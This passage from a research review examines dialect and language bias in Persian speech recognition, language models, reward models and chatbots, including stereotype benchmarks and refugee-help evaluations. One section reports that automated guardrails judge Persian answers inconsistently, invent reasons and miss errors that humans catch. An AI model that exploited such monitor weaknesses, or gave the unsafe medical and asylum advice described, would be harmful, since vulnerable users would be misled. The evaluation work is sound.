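| Kurdish | 66.6% | 32.5% | 23.9% | 19.0% | 36.7% |
| Isfahani | 45.2% | 31.5% | 23.0% | 22.6% | 37.6% |
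| Shirazi | 65.1% | 38.2% | 24.1% | 29.0% | 43.8% |
| Balochi | 78.7% | 32.4% | 31.6% | 25.0% | 44.2% |
| Yazdi | 56.3% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 31.8% | 48.1% |
| Mashhadi | 53.9% | 46.5% | 40.1% | 40.2% | 53.3% |

The average error was higher on every accent than on standard Persian, and about twice as high overall (39% against 20%). Avanegar, a commercial Iranian system, had the lowest error on standard Persian. Its error on the twelve accents averaged 25%. The gap between its accented and standard error was smaller than Whisper's in percentage points but larger in proportion.

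Whisper and Faster-Whisper are the same model running in different software, but their scores on Balochi differ by 46 points. Much of Whisper's apparent trouble with Balochi, Kurdish and Shirazi must therefore come from something other than the accent, most likely its tendency to output words that were not spoken when the audio is difficult. *PARSA-Bench* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of unspoken output in one of Google's small Gemma models, which had an average word error rate of 889% on read Persian because it sometimes repeated a clause until it reached its length limit. Its median rate was 50%, and removing the repetitions cut the average to 58%. Similar runaway output could explain why untuned Whisper's error rate was above 100% in PDID.

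Mashhadi was the hardest accent for nine of the ten recognisers. This is odd because Mashhadi is a variety of Persian from Khorasan, and Khorasani was the variety GPT-4o translated best from text. Sedghiyeh and colleagues suggest that some accents are scarce in the training data. The Mashhadi clips may also be harder to transcribe. Each category has at least 50 clips, and a few noisy films could dominate a set of that size. Agreement between the systems doesn't show which explanation is right, because they all transcribed the same clips.

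The other labels help estimate how much of a gap comes from informal speech. Avanegar's error rate was 19.4 points higher on Shirazi than on standard Persian. Its error rate on all informal speech was 16.0%, which accented clips probably raise. Informal standard speech should therefore score 16% or less, so at least 13 of the 19.4 points would remain unexplained. But the error rate was 25.7% on clips with several speakers, against 11.9% on clips with one. If most of the Shirazi clips are film dialogue, having several speakers could explain much of the remaining gap. Sedghiyeh and colleagues' charts separate read from spontaneous speech but pool the twelve accents.

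### Accents and separate languages

The labels "Kurdish" and "Balochi" could mean Persian with an accent or another language. The Kurdish clips in PSRB are almost certainly Persian. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Low-Resourced Middle Eastern Languages* (Hameed, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper small, set to Persian and without fine-tuning, on recordings of languages related to Persian. The model's word error rate was 88.9% on Southern Kurdish, 91.2% on Laki, 92.3% on Mazandarani and 95.1% on Gilaki. Faster-Whisper's 32.5% error rate on PSRB's Kurdish accents is far too low for speech in Kurdish, even allowing for the larger model and more lenient scoring.

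Fine-tuning lowered the error rate to 50.4% for Southern Kurdish with 6.9 hours of recordings and to 62.1% for Mazandarani with less than one hour. The rate for Gilaki stayed at 89.5% despite 5.4 hours of recordings. This may be partly because Gilaki lacks a standard spelling, since 38% of the Gilaki errors that Hameed and colleagues examined involved wrongly merged prefixes or suffixes. There are also regional gaps within these languages. In Southern Kurdish, 63% of the errors due to dialect were in the Khanaqin variety, which had little training data.

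### Dari, Hazaragi and Tajik speech

Dari had the smallest gap of the twelve accents in PSRB, 5.4 points on average. This is the only result here that compares Dari with Iranian Persian. In *whisper-small-dari*, latif98 reports a word error rate of 30.1% for a Whisper model fine-tuned on Dari, but on a private test set and with no Iranian speech tested for comparison. Earlier work was much smaller in scale. *Employing Hybrid Deep Neural Networks on Dari Speech* (2023) used 1,000 recordings of 20 short words.

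There seems to be no published test of speech recognition on Hazaragi. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages but does not list Hazaragi or Dari. Its training data includes more than 50 hours of speech each for Persian and Tajik, but less than 10 hours each for Gilaki and Bakhtiari.

Tajik is easy to transcribe when it is read carefully. *OmniVoice* (2026), a paper on a speech synthesiser, reports a character error rate of 3.17% on real Tajik recordings from FLEURS, a collection of people reading translations of the same sentences in 102 languages, compared with 2.63% for English. *ParsVoice* (2025) reports 2.55% for the Persian part of FLEURS, using Google's recogniser. Both the Persian and Tajik rates are low, but they come from different experiments, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a gap. Cyrillic shows the vowels, so a recogniser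 can spell Tajik largely as it sounds. A Tajik speaker might therefore get an accurate transcript but a bad translation if the transcript goes to one of the small models that failed on written Tajik.

### Collections that record a speaker's region

The largest recent collections of Persian speech give little or no information about region.

| Collection | Hours | Speakers | Kind of speech | Region |
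|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 26.0 | 373 | 4,338 | Read sentences | Volunteers may describe their accent |
| Neyshekar, version 6 | 99 | 190 | Read sentences | Not recorded |
| PDID | about 23 (training) | Not reported | Broadcasts and online video | Labelled by accent |
| PSRB | 10.4 | 756 | Films, podcasts, news and others | Labelled by accent |
| FARSDAT | Not reported | 300 | Read sentences | Ten dialect regions |

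The newer tests also do not compare regional accents. PARSA-Bench, by Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues, has tasks on speakers' age and gender but none on region. The Persian recordings in *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (2026) are all informal Tehran speech. Amirivojdan and colleagues used PSRB clips in September 2026 but did not separate the accents. The latest systems with scores for individual accents therefore seem to be from 2025.

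FARSDAT, from 1994, comes closest to a fair comparison of accents because its speakers come from ten regions and all of them read aloud. Nobody seems to have published current recognisers' scores on it by region. However, many people move towards the standard pronunciation when they read. To avoid that, researchers could record people from Tehran and Shiraz on the same model of phone, first reading the same sentences and then describing the same pictures in their own words.

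## Tests for prejudice about regions and their speakers

A high error rate on Mashhadi speech is accuracy bias, but it does not show whether a language model would also describe a Mashhadi writer as ignorant or recommend the writer for worse jobs. Researchers test for such prejudice in two main ways. In a *matched comparison*, they give a model the same content in standard and regional form and compare its judgements of the writers. In a *stereotype question*, they ask the model to choose between two groups when the text gives no basis for choosing. German has a detailed matched comparison, but Persian seems to have only stereotype questions.

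### Matched comparisons

The method comes from sociolinguistics. Around 1960, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues recorded bilingual people in both of their languages and asked listeners to rate the speakers' character. The listeners did not know they were hearing each person twice, so any difference between a speaker's two ratings came from the language.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation. They put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability of possible next words, such as *lazy*. The association between a word *x* and the dialect is the average of a log ratio over the *n* pairs:

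$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P(x \mid \text{dialect text } i)}{P(x \mid \text{standard text } i)}$$

A value of 0 means the dialect makes no difference. If a model gives *lazy* a probability of 2% after a dialect tweet and 1% after its translation, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69.

GPT-4 was the newest of the 12 model versions tested. It linked writers of African American English most strongly with the adjectives *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. When the prompt named African Americans instead of showing the dialect, the top five adjectives were all positive, including *intelligent* and *brilliant*. In hypothetical trials in which the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

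The results show that a dialect alone can trigger prejudice, but they don't predict which stereotypes a model would apply to someone from Isfahan or Kabul, because African American English is associated with race more than region, and American stereotypes about race have their own history.

### The German test

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* comes closer to the Persian case because it covers regional varieties. The study used 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated the articles into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini and nine open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

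Each prompt described two writers, one of standard German and one of a dialect. Some prompts showed a passage by each writer, and others only named the variety, as in "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". The researchers tested six traits that Germans in surveys associate with dialect speakers: uneducated, careless, closed-minded, temperamental, rural and friendly.

In the word task, the model assigned each of ten adjectives to one of the two writers. Five adjectives fitted the stereotype and five described its opposite. The score is

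$$\text{bias} = \frac{D_{\text{stereotype}}}{D_{\text{all}}} + \frac{S_{\text{opposite}}}{S_{\text{all}}} - 1$$

where *D* counts the adjectives given to the dialect writer and *S* those given to the standard writer. If the dialect writer gets four words like *illiterate* and one like *scholarly*, and the standard writer gets the rest, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means that the model followed the stereotype every time.

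In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation, such as who should visit a job-fair stall for psychiatrists and who should visit one for farmworkers. A stereotyped choice scored +1 and the reverse scored −1, so an average of 0.91 means that about 96% of choices followed the stereotype. The table gives the highest scores.

| Task | Model saw dialect text | Model saw only the dialect's name |
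|---|---|---|
| Word task | Uneducated: 1.00 (GPT-5 Mini) | Uneducated: 0.98 (GPT-5 Mini and Gemma 3 12B) |
| Decision task | Uneducated: 0.91 (GPT-5 Mini) | Uneducated: 0.93 (Gemma 3 27B) |

Typical scores were lower. In the word task, the average across models was about 0.5 for articles on biography and on geography. Still, scores differed significantly from zero for 113 of the 120 combinations of model, trait and type of prompt in the word task, and for 117 in the decision task.

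Some of these differences did not match human opinion. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but in the word task most of the significant results for this trait linked them with being unfriendly. The link with *rural* is partly accurate, since German dialects have more speakers outside the cities. The link with *uneducated* is the clearest evidence of harm because it led to different job recommendations for writers of the same text.

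Two of the seven varieties, North Frisian and Saterfrisian, belong to Frisian, which is a separate language from German, much as Mazandarani is separate from Persian. But the results for all seven were similar, so leaving out the Frisian ones would probably change little.

Larger models were more prejudiced. The researchers compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families on all six traits. In the decision task with dialect texts, the larger model scored significantly higher in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference.

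### Rating one writer at a time

A score near 1 shows that a model answers consistently, but its bias against the dialect writer may be slight. The German prompts always presented two writers, and the word task required the model to assign each adjective to one of them. If a model assigns a 55% probability to the dialect writer being the less educated of the two and always gives its more likely answer, it will choose that writer every time and score 1.

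Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, measured how much the side-by-side format matters. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann's team and had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated the tweets separately in one condition and in pairs in another. The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

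$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{standard}-\text{dialect}}}{s_{\text{standard}-\text{dialect}}}$$

By convention, an effect size (*d*) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated tweets separately, they favoured standard English, but the differences were mostly small to medium. For ratings of how articulate a tweet was, *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. Rating the tweets in pairs increased DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes by 52% on average, and most differences also grew in the other two models.

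The German scores are therefore a better guide to how a chatbot ranks two job applicants for an employer than to how it treats a single user who writes in Bavarian.

The format may also explain part of the effect of naming a dialect. In the German decision task, naming a dialect produced stronger prejudice than showing it in 88% of the 52 significant comparisons, out of 60 in total. In the word task, it did so in 70% of 44 significant comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect increased the differences in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when the tweets appeared in pairs. When the models rated tweets separately, naming did not consistently have this effect, and the differences were smaller in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

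These results seem to conflict with those of Hofmann and colleagues, whose models gave flattering answers about a named group, but Hofmann's prompts named a race and the later ones named a dialect. Developers train chatbots to avoid racist statements and probably pay less attention to dialect, as the German researchers suggest. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a Persian-language model's polite answer about "Afghans" would be weak evidence of how it would judge someone who writes in Hazaragi.

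### What a Persian version would need

No one seems to have published a matched comparison for Persian varieties, so it is unknown whether models judge a Shirazi or Kabuli writer less favourably than a Tehrani who writes the same thing.

The test by Jafari and colleagues could supply much of the material, since it pairs six regional Persian varieties with standard Persian. Researchers could put both versions into prompts like Hofmann's. With 100 pairs per variety, the margin of error on *d* would be about 0.2, low enough to detect a difference like the one in articulateness ratings but not a small one.

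A good test would also need versions in everyday Tehrani speech. Shirazi sentences differ from written standard Persian partly because they are informal, and a model might mark down any informal writer. If it rated Tehrani and Shirazi sentences equally low, the cause would be informality. Misspelled standard sentences would show whether the model is just reacting to unusual spelling. The traits should come from surveys of Iranians and Afghans, because a translated German list could miss the stereotypes that matter.

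### Stereotype questions in Persian

Questions that test for stereotypes name the groups, so they need no dialect text. *Measuring Gender Bias in Language Models in Farsi* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example translated from an English test. A boy and a girl stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher. Asked who is good at maths, a model should choose "not enough information". In a second version, the girl finds the class too easy and the boy is afraid of failing, so the answer is the girl. A model that chooses the boy in the first version is relying on a stereotype, and if it also chooses him in the second, it is letting the stereotype override the text. The paper's questions cover gender but not region.

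*PBBQ* (Farsi, Bali and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger Persian test of this kind. The researchers collected stereotypes from Telegram, Instagram and X, including channels devoted to ethnic jokes, and wrote others with the help of news articles. Social scientists removed those with little relevance to Iran, which left 307. The researchers then asked 250 people whether they had heard or believed each one and kept those that more than 60% recognised or accepted. They wrote the ambiguous versions of the questions by hand and used the language model o1-mini to write the continuations that resolve the ambiguity. The test has more than 37,000 questions, built from 276 templates in 16 categories.

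Three categories concern origin: ethnicity, nationality and "domestic area" (a person's region within the country). Afghans, the largest foreign group in Iran, would most naturally fall under nationality. But the researchers don't list the groups in each category or report scores for individual groups, so the results give no specific information about Afghans, Azeris or Gilaks.

For open questions, they define the score with this formula:

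$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log P_i(\text{stereotyped group}) - \log P_i(\text{other group})\right]$$

The researchers state that the score for open questions runs from −1 to 1, but a difference between logarithms has no such limits. GPT-4o chose "unknown" for every open question on disability and had a score of exactly 0.0000, which suggests that the researchers subtracted the probabilities rather than their logarithms. If so, a score of 0.05 means that the model gave the stereotyped group a probability 5 percentage points higher than the other group. For settled questions, the score is the model's accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the right answer contradicts it. The table gives averages over eight models.

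| Category | Open questions: chose "unknown" | Open questions: bias | Settled questions: accuracy | Settled questions: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region within the country | 53% | 0.048 | 67% | 0.047 |
| Ethnicity | 68% | 0.022 | 57% | −0.107 |
| Nationality | 67% | 0.052 | 52% | 0.106 |
| Education | 58% | 0.137 | 69% | 0.020 |
| All 16 categories | 57% | 0.073 | 61% | 0.040 |

On open questions, all three categories of origin had less bias than average, and education had the most. The averages combine very different models, however. On region, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 99.9% of the time and had a bias of 0.014. Llama 3.1 8B never chose "unknown", but its bias was only 0.042, because it guessed in both directions almost equally. Maral, a Persian version of Mistral 7B, had a bias of 0.001 because its answers were close to random. A low score can therefore mean caution, inconsistent guessing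 or a failure to understand the question. Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest bias on region, at 0.132. (The detailed tables print the regional scores under "property ownership", but their averages match those for region.)

Results varied even more on the settled questions about ethnicity. GPT-4o was 19 points more accurate when the answer fitted the stereotype, while Dorna-legacy, a Persian version of Llama, was 66 points more accurate when the answer contradicted it. Such a large reversal probably comes from the wording of a few questions. The 2,720 ethnicity questions come from only 15 templates, with different names and details filled in. If a model tends to get a template's questions all right or all wrong, the category is little more informative than 15 separate questions, which would have a margin of error of about 25 points.

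Farsi and colleagues also report that Persian-specific models reproduce human opinions more closely, and Maral came closest. But a model that splits its answers almost evenly will look similar to any group with divided opinions, so Maral's result may only reflect its near-random answers.

The test probably underestimates some forms of prejudice. Developers train chatbots on multiple-choice questions and often reward caution about named groups, so GPT-4o's high rate of "unknown" answers doesn't show how it would treat a job application written in regional Persian.

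### Reward models and earlier stages of training

Prejudice or accuracy bias could enter a model at several stages. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) followed English dialects through the whole process, mostly with open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and pairs of texts with the same meaning. Most of the study concerns accuracy and cost, not opinions about speakers.

| Stage | What Yang measured | Result for African American English |
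|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Extra tokens per word | 0.07 |
| Tokenizer, swapped for single characters | Change in the accuracy gap | Wider in five models, narrower in four |
| Pretrained model | Extra loss per token | 0.56 |
| Finished model | Loss of accuracy on reasoning problems | 3.1 points, against at most 1.2 for typos or translation |

Chatbot training often uses a *reward model*, a separate model that scores answers to imitate human preferences. The chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores, so it can pick up any prejudice in the scoring. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problem in standard and African American English, each time followed by the same correct answer. The scores should have been equal, but on average they differed significantly in eight of the ten models.

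On average, the reward models gave higher scores to the standard version for algorithm problems (by 0.43) and to the dialect version for logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14). For mathematics, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. All these effects were small, with *d* at most 0.25.

These differences may have little influence on a chatbot, because training mainly depends on how a reward model ranks answers to the same question. If a dialect question lowers every answer's score equally, the ranking doesn't change. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking more directly. Reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English than on standard ones, and they often preferred the standard text in a pair. A chatbot trained with such a model would learn to avoid the dialect in its own answers and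 get less reliable guidance about which dialect answers are good.

Yang also scored single words as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored higher than words found only in the standard texts, such as *calculate* and *regardless*. These words differ in meaning as well as dialect, so the result is weak evidence of a preference for dialect.

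Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. But the study trained no models, so it can show that finished components treat the dialects differently but not which stage caused the difference. Nobody seems to have run similar tests on reward models with Persian varieties.

### Scarce data and slanted data

Scarce data could make prejudice worse. *Why the Unexpected?* (Barkhordar, Thapa and colleagues, 2024), a study of political bias in Persian models, suggests that smaller and less varied collections of text can concentrate bias, but it does not test this. If a model has seen only 50 sentences about people from some town and 40 of them are jokes, the jokes will dominate what it learns about those people.

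But a scarcity of dialect text can also hide prejudice, since a model that does not recognise Shirazi cannot apply a stereotype about Shirazis to it. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted African American English better and were also more prejudiced against its speakers. The German results for larger models were similar. A future model that reads regional Persian well might therefore show prejudice that today's small models lack. However, both studies varied model size and not the amount of dialect text, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of data.

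Results for the seven German varieties also suggest that scarce training data is not the main cause of the bias. Bavarian has millions of speakers and Saterfrisian about 2,000, so models have almost certainly trained on much more Bavarian. Yet the average scores for *careless* ranged only from 0.70 to 0.90 across the seven varieties, and differences on the other traits were also small. The models may treat Bavarian and Saterfrisian alike as "dialect" and apply the same stereotype to both.

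Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, studied a situation much like that of regional Persian. Most written Egyptian Arabic follows the speech of Cairo, and Sa'idi, the less prestigious variety of southern Egypt, is rare in online text. They built 134 sets of sentences that differed only in whether they used Cairene, Sa'idi or meaningless forms. Four of five models gave the Cairene sentence the highest probability about 80% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so about half the time. When the Cairene sentence ranked first, the models ranked the Sa'idi sentence above the meaningless one in about 90% of cases, so they did not treat Sa'idi as mere error.

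A model can assign a form a low probability without linking its speakers to any trait, though the researchers call this result a bias against Sa'idi. Training rewards a model for predicting the more common form. One of the five models had extra training on Egyptian text and still strongly favored Cairene, probably because that text was mostly Cairene. Similarly, extra training on Iranian text would not necessarily improve results for Shirazi.

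The content of training text may matter more than its quantity. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open collections contain too little African American English and often misrepresent it. It also cites evidence that one widely used list of blocked words removes a disproportionate amount of the dialect. Persian may have a similar problem, since ethnic jokes are common online. PBBQ cites a study that classed 82.1% of the Iranian jokes in its sample as ethnic. Adding more text about people from Rasht, rather than text written by them, could strengthen a stereotype.

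To separate the effect of text written by Shirazis from the effect of jokes about them, researchers could train four copies of a small model that differ only in their regional text. Two would get a little text written by Shirazis and two would get a lot. One copy in each pair would also get jokes about Shirazis in standard Persian. A matched comparison on all four would show whether prejudice falls with more text by Shirazis and whether it rises with the jokes. Testing current models for undetected prejudice would take much less computation, because a matched comparison requires no training.

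## Observations of chatbots and translation tools in use

Benchmarks and stereotype tests use right answers set in advance, but chatbot users ask open questions, and a fluent reply can still be dangerous. Most of the evidence on such replies comes from small organisations whose staff read and judge them. They find errors that multiple-choice tests miss, but they usually test few prompts, and companies often replace the tested products within months.

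### Refugees' questions in four languages

In 2025 Taraaz, a nonprofit founded by the human rights researcher Roya Pakzad, worked with Respond Crisis Translation, which provides translators for refugees, on the *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025). Experts wrote 120 prompts on topics such as healthcare, asylum procedure and school enrolment. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered in English and in Iranian Persian (which the dataset calls Farsi), Arabic, Pashto or Central Kurdish (Sorani). Eight native-speaking linguists rated the answers on six points: practical usefulness, factual accuracy, tone and empathy, fairness, safety and privacy, and whether the model refused or withheld information.

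According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, answers in all four languages were less accurate, less specific and less empathetic than the English ones, whichever model produced them. The gaps were widest in Kurdish and Pashto, and one linguist described some of the Kurdish output as complete nonsense. Respond Crisis Translation ranks the languages but gives no average score for each.

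The linguists completed 655 evaluations, less than half of the 1,440 needed to test every prompt on every model in all four languages. Each language had two linguists and an average of about 164 evaluations. One strict rater could account for part of a language's gap, so the ranking of languages is less certain than the finding that English did better.

Respond Crisis Translation describes a Persian answer that advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which represents the government the person had fled. The advice would suit an ordinary expatriate. The Persian may have been fluent, so a translation score would not detect the mistake. The organization doesn't say whether the English answer avoided it, so this dangerous answer isn't necessarily evidence of a gap between languages.

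A medical question gives clearer evidence of a gap. The user had chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, which can be signs of tuberculosis, and could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. Every non-English answer listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list any and urged the user to get professional care, but it never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

Respond Crisis Translation attributes such gaps to a lack of training data. But Gemini's caution was also missing in Arabic, which has far more text online than Central Kurdish. Developers may instead have done most of their safety training in English. An evaluation of finished products cannot show which explanation is right.

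Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated the same answers, including its own. It found problems of tone and empathy in 159 cases, while the linguists found them in 241. The linguists often marked fairness as "unsure", but Gemini never did, and it sometimes credited an answer with a safety warning it did not contain. Neither set of ratings is fully reliable on facts. Taraaz warns that the linguists did not check every law and organisation the models named, and Gemini had no search tool to check any.

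Both organisations have a stake in the result. Respond Crisis Translation campaigns against replacing human translators, and the dataset's terms require users to acknowledge that human interpreters remain essential. The linguists also knew which answer was in English. The direction of the gap fits the benchmark results for models of that generation, but independent raters might find a larger or smaller one.

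### Automatic safety checkers

Organisations that offer chatbots to refugees cannot have a linguist read every answer. Many use a *guardrail*, a program that checks each answer against a written policy. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a post for the software organisation Mozilla.ai, Pakzad and Nissani (2026) tested whether guardrails work as well in Persian as in English.

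The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in English and had a person check identical Persian versions. The three models from the refugee evaluation answered all 60, and three guardrails judged the answers. FlowJudge scored them from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe), Glider scored them from 0 to 4, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano marked each answer as pass or fail. Each guardrail judged every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Persian. One researcher, a fluent Persian speaker, also rated the answers. The table compares these ratings with FlowJudge's scores under the English policy.

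| Model | Human, Persian answers | Human, English answers | FlowJudge, Persian answers | FlowJudge, English answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.31 | 4.53 | 4.72 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 3.93 | 4.56 | 4.16 |
| Mistral Small | 3.55 | 4.10 | 4.65 | 4.20 |

The human rated all three models lower in Persian. FlowJudge rated GPT-4o and Mistral Small higher in Persian, so an organisation that relied on it would have believed its Persian users were getting the safer answers. Under the English policy, Glider rated the Persian answers worse, as the human did, but it scored all the answers much lower than the human did.

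The human ratings are uncertain because they come from one person's reading of 30 scenarios and the gaps between English and Persian vary with the scale. In the table, the gaps are 0.22 for Gemini, 0.27 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for Mistral Small. On Glider's scale, which Pakzad and Nissani also report, they are 0.07, 0.13 and 0.94. Only Mistral Small has a large Persian deficit on both scales.

Changing the language of the policy should not change the verdict, but it changed Glider's score by at least 2 points for 78 of the 180 answers (43%). FlowJudge's score changed that much for only 3 answers, but it rated nearly everything highly, so its scores could change only a little. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict on an average of 15% of the answers over three runs. Glider ran only once, so some of its changes may be variation that would also appear if it judged the same answer twice under the same policy.

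The guardrails also gave false reasons, more often when the policy or the answer was in Persian. Glider criticised one answer for misusing religious terms that did not appear in it. In another case it treated the user as Syrian, though the prompt mentioned no nationality.

Some errors got past the guardrails because the guardrails had no way to look anything up. An Iranian in Milan whose asylum claim had failed asked how many days remained to appeal. The models' answers ranged from about 15 to 30 days and sometimes differed between Persian and English. FlowJudge approved such answers as clear and factual, although a user who believed the wrong number could miss the deadline.

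### Machine translation in Afghan asylum claims

In 2023, several reports described how translation errors harmed Afghans seeking asylum in the United States. In the best-known case, described in the AI Incident Database's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, a US agency denied a Pashto speaker's claim because her written statement did not match what she had said aloud. An automated tool had reportedly changed "I" to "we" in the written version. The same error could easily occur in Dari, where *raftam* ("I went") and *raftim* ("we went") differ by one written letter and speakers usually leave out the pronoun.

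A 40% figure from that year has two versions. In Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, a translator said that relying on machine translation would make at least 40% of asylum decisions incorrect. Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* reported a translator's estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. A problem in a case does not always lead to a wrong decision, and people with damaged cases are more likely to seek out a crisis translation group. Neither version measures how often machine translation makes errors in Dari or Pashto.

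The reports also cover Persian less than Pashto, a separate language. In a 2023 PBS NewsHour interview carried by OPB, the reporter Andrew Deck said a translator had found that the tools translated military ranks poorly in both Pashto and Dari. Such errors matter for Afghans whose claims depend on their service in the former army.

The tools have improved since then, but the institutions around them have changed less, and in some ways for the worse. In April 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union and 52 other organisations petitioned the US government for new rules on interpreters in asylum interviews (ACLU, 2024). Wright's University of Chicago thesis describes policy changes in 2025 that weakened federal language-access requirements and made interpreters harder to get. Browning (2025), in *The Automation of Deportation*, examines AI tools that help officials decide whether to release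 someone from immigration detention and on what terms. These tools also raise questions of bias, but their errors need not involve translation.

In its account of the refugee evaluation, Respond Crisis Translation says that asylum seekers still rely on machine translation for hundreds of documents and that officials still deny claims over the inconsistencies it creates. The group is building a system to track such denials. Nobody seems to have published a count of these denials for 2023 or for today's tools, so it's unknown whether better translation has made them less common.

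### Chatbot answers about Iran

In March 2026, during the war that followed the US and Israeli strikes on Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared chatbots' answers in Persian and English. For the ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 about antisemitism and the war, giving each model each prompt ten times in each language.

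The ADL says it used eight prompts and collected 800 answers, but eight prompts would give 8 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 640. "Eight" is probably a mistake, because the appendix refers to a "Prompt 10" and ten prompts would give exactly 800. The ADL's summary also says that Gemini's Persian answers treated American involvement in the war as hypothetical, but the words it quotes appear under Claude's name in the appendix.

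The ADL found that all four models answered better in English. When asked whether recent US behaviour was "Jewlike", Gemini called the term antisemitic in English. In Persian, where the equivalent, *yahudi-sefat*, is a common insult, it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. When asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet for the Jews, Grok said in English that there was no credible evidence and called the idea a conspiracy theory. Of the three Persian answers the ADL prints, two denied the claim only in a strict or simple sense.

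It is hard to judge how much softer the Persian answers were. The ADL translated them into English with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a native speaker checked only a random sample of 20 and some key passages, so translation could have blurred the wording of the rest. The researchers compared themes and did not count how many answers rejected a stereotype, so they did not measure the size of the gap. They also chose prompts that a user drawn to conspiracy theories might write, and ordinary users may see smaller differences.

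The ADL's researchers judged answers by what they call a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, and some of the English answers they rated higher cite the ADL. People disagree about where criticism of Israel becomes antisemitic, so a Persian answer that hedges on that question is weaker evidence of a fault than one that overlooks a slur.

The factual gaps do not depend on that judgement. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none. Claude gave the date of the war and the number of American dead in English, while several of its Persian answers described the war as a future possibility. One Persian answer reported the war correctly, so Claude could find the information when writing in Persian, but not reliably.

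The ADL could not explain this, but a likely reason is that chatbots search the web less often for Persian questions. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* (2026), a joint study with the Persian fact-checking group Factnameh, tested newer models on 36 Persian and 12 English prompts about Iranian politics in August 2026. Web search was available throughout, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for only 21% of the Persian prompts, against 54% of the same prompts in English. The English figure is based on only 24 answers (12 prompts asked twice), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A model that does not search has only its training data, which will not include a war that began the month before, and adding more Persian text to pretraining would not fix that.

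Gazzetta and Factnameh withdrew two reports on how DeepSeek and Mistral chose Persian sources after learning that their testing platform had sent both models' searches through Exa, an outside search engine. They then repeated the test, once using each company's own search and once using Exa for all seven models.

When they asked the same question twice, the answer's political rating changed for 4% to 21% of prompts, depending on the model and the search engine. A single screenshot of a bad Persian answer is therefore poor evidence of what most users would see. The ADL's design was better in this respect because it used ten repetitions, but the ADL published no figures on how much the answers varied.

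AI agents, which carry out a series of steps instead of answering one question, depend even more on what they can reach online. In *Three AI Agents, Two Countries, and One Very Uneven World Wide Web*, Pakzad (2026) asked Meta's Muse, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to fill gaps in a World Bank database of government purchasing. Each agent worked on the United States in English and on Iran in Persian, and had to prefer official sources.

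Claude could not load either country's page, so it used World Bank data for 2018, while the live site had a profile from 2022. It also asked for permission to open websites nine times for each country, whereas GPT asked once at the start. These differences came from the products, not the language. This was a single trial, and the language changed along with the country, so a worse Iranian result could come from Persian, from Iranian government websites or from how little information Iran publishes. Testing all four combinations of country and language would separate some of these causes.

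### State media in training text

Governments that control the press also influence what models learn, because news sites are a large and free source of text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared CulturaX, an open collection of web text, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with that news. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

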